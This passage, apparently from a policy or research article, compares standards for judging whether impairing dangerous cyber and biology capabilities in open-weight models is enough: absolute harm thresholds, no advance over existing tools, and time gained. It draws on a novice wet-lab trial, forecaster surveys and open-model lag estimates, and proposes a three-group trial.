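OpenAI sets similar levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic dropped cybersecurity from its thresholds in February 2026 without ever having set a threshold for it.

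A fixed threshold stays equally strict as other models get more dangerous. But phrases like "significantly help" in these thresholds don't correspond to any number, so a developer can't tell what score would put an impaired model below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues tried to translate the companies' thresholds into expected harm. They produced tentative figures for cybersecurity but found too little evidence in biology to support any.

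California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. But a rise in harm of that size would be hard to detect. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so an extra $1 billion would be 0.2% of the central estimate. The comparison is rough because the estimate includes spending on defence, while SB 53 counts damage from a single incident.

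### No advance on what is already available

A developer could instead require only that a model add no danger beyond that of existing tools, as Moonshot did for K3.1 Pro. Meeting this standard usually takes much less impairment. In the invented example, the intact model adds $100 million of harm compared with a world without AI. If an existing open-weight model adds $90 million, the new one adds only $10 million more.

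Companies judge a model's risk against different baselines. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is set against a world "without generative AI", while OpenAI also considers marginal risk, which depends on what other developers have released. The same model could therefore fail Google DeepMind's standard and pass OpenAI's.

A no-advance rule also can't catch increases in harm that are too small for its test to detect. Suppose each new model adds 5% more harm than the last, and no available test can detect that difference. Every release would pass, but after ten of them the harm would be 63% higher. Developers could prevent this drift by comparing each model with the best one available on a fixed date, which would make the rule close to an absolute threshold.

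### Time gained

A third standard accepts that equal ability will eventually become freely available and asks how long an impairment delays it. The delay lasts until another developer releases an open-weight model with the same ability, or until someone restores the ability in the impaired model:

time gained = the shorter of the time until an equal open model appears and the time until someone restores the ability

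Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best hosted models in general ability by an average of four months from January to May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the leading open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The measured lag therefore depends on how recently a strong open-weight model came out. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

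The lag in cybersecurity seems to be longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that two open-weight models from 2026 trailed hosted models by four to seven months, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The better model, GLM-5.2, trailed by about four months on short tasks that test particular skills and by nearly seven on long simulated attacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months.

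These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a wider gap on the hardest tasks, such as producing complete exploits on ExploitBench, which K3 never did. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest hosted American models.

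None of these estimates covers biology separately, and AISI cautions against applying its results to other capabilities.

Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on its index of general ability, so open models were gaining roughly 2 points a month. If dangerous abilities improved at the same rate on a similar scale, an impairment of 4 points would delay access to them by about two months. The delay would be much shorter if someone could restore the abilities within a week of release, and there would be no delay if a rival open-weight model already had them.

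AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best hosted models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. A few extra months could help a browser maker but would do less to protect equipment that owners rarely update.

The time gained also depends on what other developers do. If only one developer impairs its model, the delay ends when another releases a comparable model without the impairment. If all the leading open-weight developers impaired their models, the delay would last as long as they continued to do so.

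For software exploitation, time gained is probably the most useful of the three standards, because defenders can use the time and an equally capable model will probably appear soon anyway. For biological weapons, an absolute threshold makes more sense, because a single success could kill a great many people and a few months' delay would do little to help anyone prepare.

### The laboratory trial

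Setting a threshold for biology would require knowing how much models help people in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, reports the largest public trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. Participants had eight weeks to complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

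Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models cutting novices' chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The threshold might be set at no increase in success, or at a doubling. Both lie well inside this interval, so the trial can't establish whether the models' effect was above or below either one. Five more successes in the group with models would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to about 1.8. By a standard calculation, a trial would need around 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, and about 1,000 in each to detect a rise from 6.6% to 10%.

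The trial does contain some evidence of a benefit. People with models did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the range includes 1, which would mean no effect.

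Repeated attempts did not seem to overcome some of the obstacles. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked within the eight weeks, and most still failed. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right materials. The paper suggests that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. This fits the argument that hidden errors hold novices back, although these errors came from intact models.

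The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways, since participants received a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. But newer models may help more, and the paper warns against using its results as a worst-case estimate.

### What forecasters expect

Some researchers have asked experts to estimate how the risk of a disaster depends on what models can do. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the laboratory trial's results came out. The median forecast was that 27% of participants with models would complete the core tasks, more than five times the actual rate. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate.

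The survey also asked about the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the trial's results. When the survey then asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, the median rose to 0.7%.

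A successful impairment that brought the success rate back from 25% to 5% would lower the yearly risk from about 0.7% to 0.3%. If every such outbreak killed 100,000 people, that would save an average of 400 lives a year.

That reading overstates the benefit of impairment, because the forecasters treated the imagined trial as a sign of what models in general could do by then. Impairing one model would not change the others. The forecasts also varied widely in the first survey, where the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, though the range narrowed later.

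*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a steeper increase. The median forecast among its 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if models reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. But the models in the laboratory trial were chosen for their strong results on biology benchmarks, and they gave novices no clear advantage at completing the core tasks. A forecast that depends mainly on benchmark scores may therefore overstate both the danger from novices and how much a lower score would reduce it.

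### The comparison nobody has made

No published study has measured how much an impaired model helps people compared with an intact version of the same model. The studies of unlearning and filtering compare the two versions on tests without human users, and the laboratory trial had human users but included only intact models.

A trial that closed this gap would need three groups, one without a model, one with the intact model and one with the impaired version. It could then report:

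share of uplift removed = (success with intact model − success with impaired model) / (success with intact model − success without a model)

If 7% of participants succeeded without a model, 17% with the intact model and 10% with the impaired one, impairment would have removed 70% of the uplift. Detecting the difference between 17% and 10% would take about 370 people in each group, several times as many as in the laboratory trial. If the intact model gave no measurable help, as in that trial, the share of uplift removed would be meaningless. Such a trial should start with a model and a task for which researchers have already found clear uplift.

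As with test scores, the result for an open-weight model would mean little unless someone had first made a serious attempt to restore the impaired capability.

The comparison would be much easier in cybersecurity, where an agent can carry out the attack itself. An attack on AISI's simulated company network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46. At that price, a hundred runs with an impaired version of a model and a hundred with an intact version would cost about $9,200. This would measure what the model can do alone rather than how much it helps a person, but it would show whether a small loss on a test grows or disappears over a long attack. Moonshot has already trained the two versions of K3.1 Pro needed for such a comparison.
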